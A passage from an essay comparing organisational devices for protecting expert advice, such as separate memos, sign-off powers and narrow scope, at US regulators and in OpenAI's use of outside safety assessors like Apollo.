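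Mother Jones went further and argued that OpenAI's control over the terms means the assessments aren't truly independent. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of the terms comes mostly from the assessors themselves. Independence also varies between stages of the work. Apollo depends on OpenAI for access and for part of its evidence, but it writes its own conclusions and can describe what it could not examine. A weak assessment that clearly states its limits is less dangerous than one that lets readers believe the assessors saw everything.

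The first reports will help to show whether the arrangement works. A report that only confirms OpenAI's own claims would be hard to interpret, because either the models could be safe or the problems could lie outside the assessment's scope. Even one case in which an assessor reported a serious flaw that OpenAI had missed, and OpenAI changed a training run because of it, would be more informative. It would show that an assessor with limited access can influence an important decision from within its remit.

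### Comparing the devices

The FCC and OpenAI use some of the same organisational measures. The FCC mainly wanted to stop its bureaus from ignoring economists, while OpenAI also wants to prevent assessors from learning or revealing too much.

| Device | Influence beyond the remit | Advice inside the remit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memo | Limits it somewhat, because readers can see whose view is whose | Protects it | Good on disagreement reaching decision-makers, weak on whether decisions change |
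| Sign-off | Can increase it, because delay is a bargaining tool | Protects it strongly | Long use and interviews, but no controlled comparison |
| Narrow scope | Limits it | Protects the agreed questions and excludes others | Known terms, but few results yet |
| Restricted contact | Limits it | Probably weakens it | Indirect, mostly from one study of laboratories |
| Own reporting line | May increase it if nobody else has the expertise | Protects it | Consistent interviews in several agencies, but weak statistical evidence |

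A separate memo is probably the safest of the five. It adds no power to delay anything, and its main drawback is the time people spend writing and reading it. The FTC's files show that lawyers and economists with separate memos submit very different views of the same claims. But a memo can't help if the author has already softened it to please a manager, so the memo and the reporting line work better together. The FCC introduced both at once, so nobody can tell from its experience how much each contributed.

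Sign-off powers need more careful design because staff could use them to influence matters outside their expertise. Suppose an economics office can hold a rule for two months, and the bureau that wrote it has a deadline in six weeks. The office could demand changes that have nothing to do with economics, and the bureau might accept them to meet its deadline. The agency could reduce this danger by giving the office a deadline too, requiring written reasons that concern only the economic analysis, and letting the agency's head overrule it. The economists could still force the agency to consider their objections, but they would find it harder to trade their approval for other concessions.

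An agency could also read a year of these written reasons and count how many really concerned economics. If most did, its sign-off would probably be working as intended. The count would miss any bargain that the economists and the bureau struck by telephone before anyone wrote a reason down.
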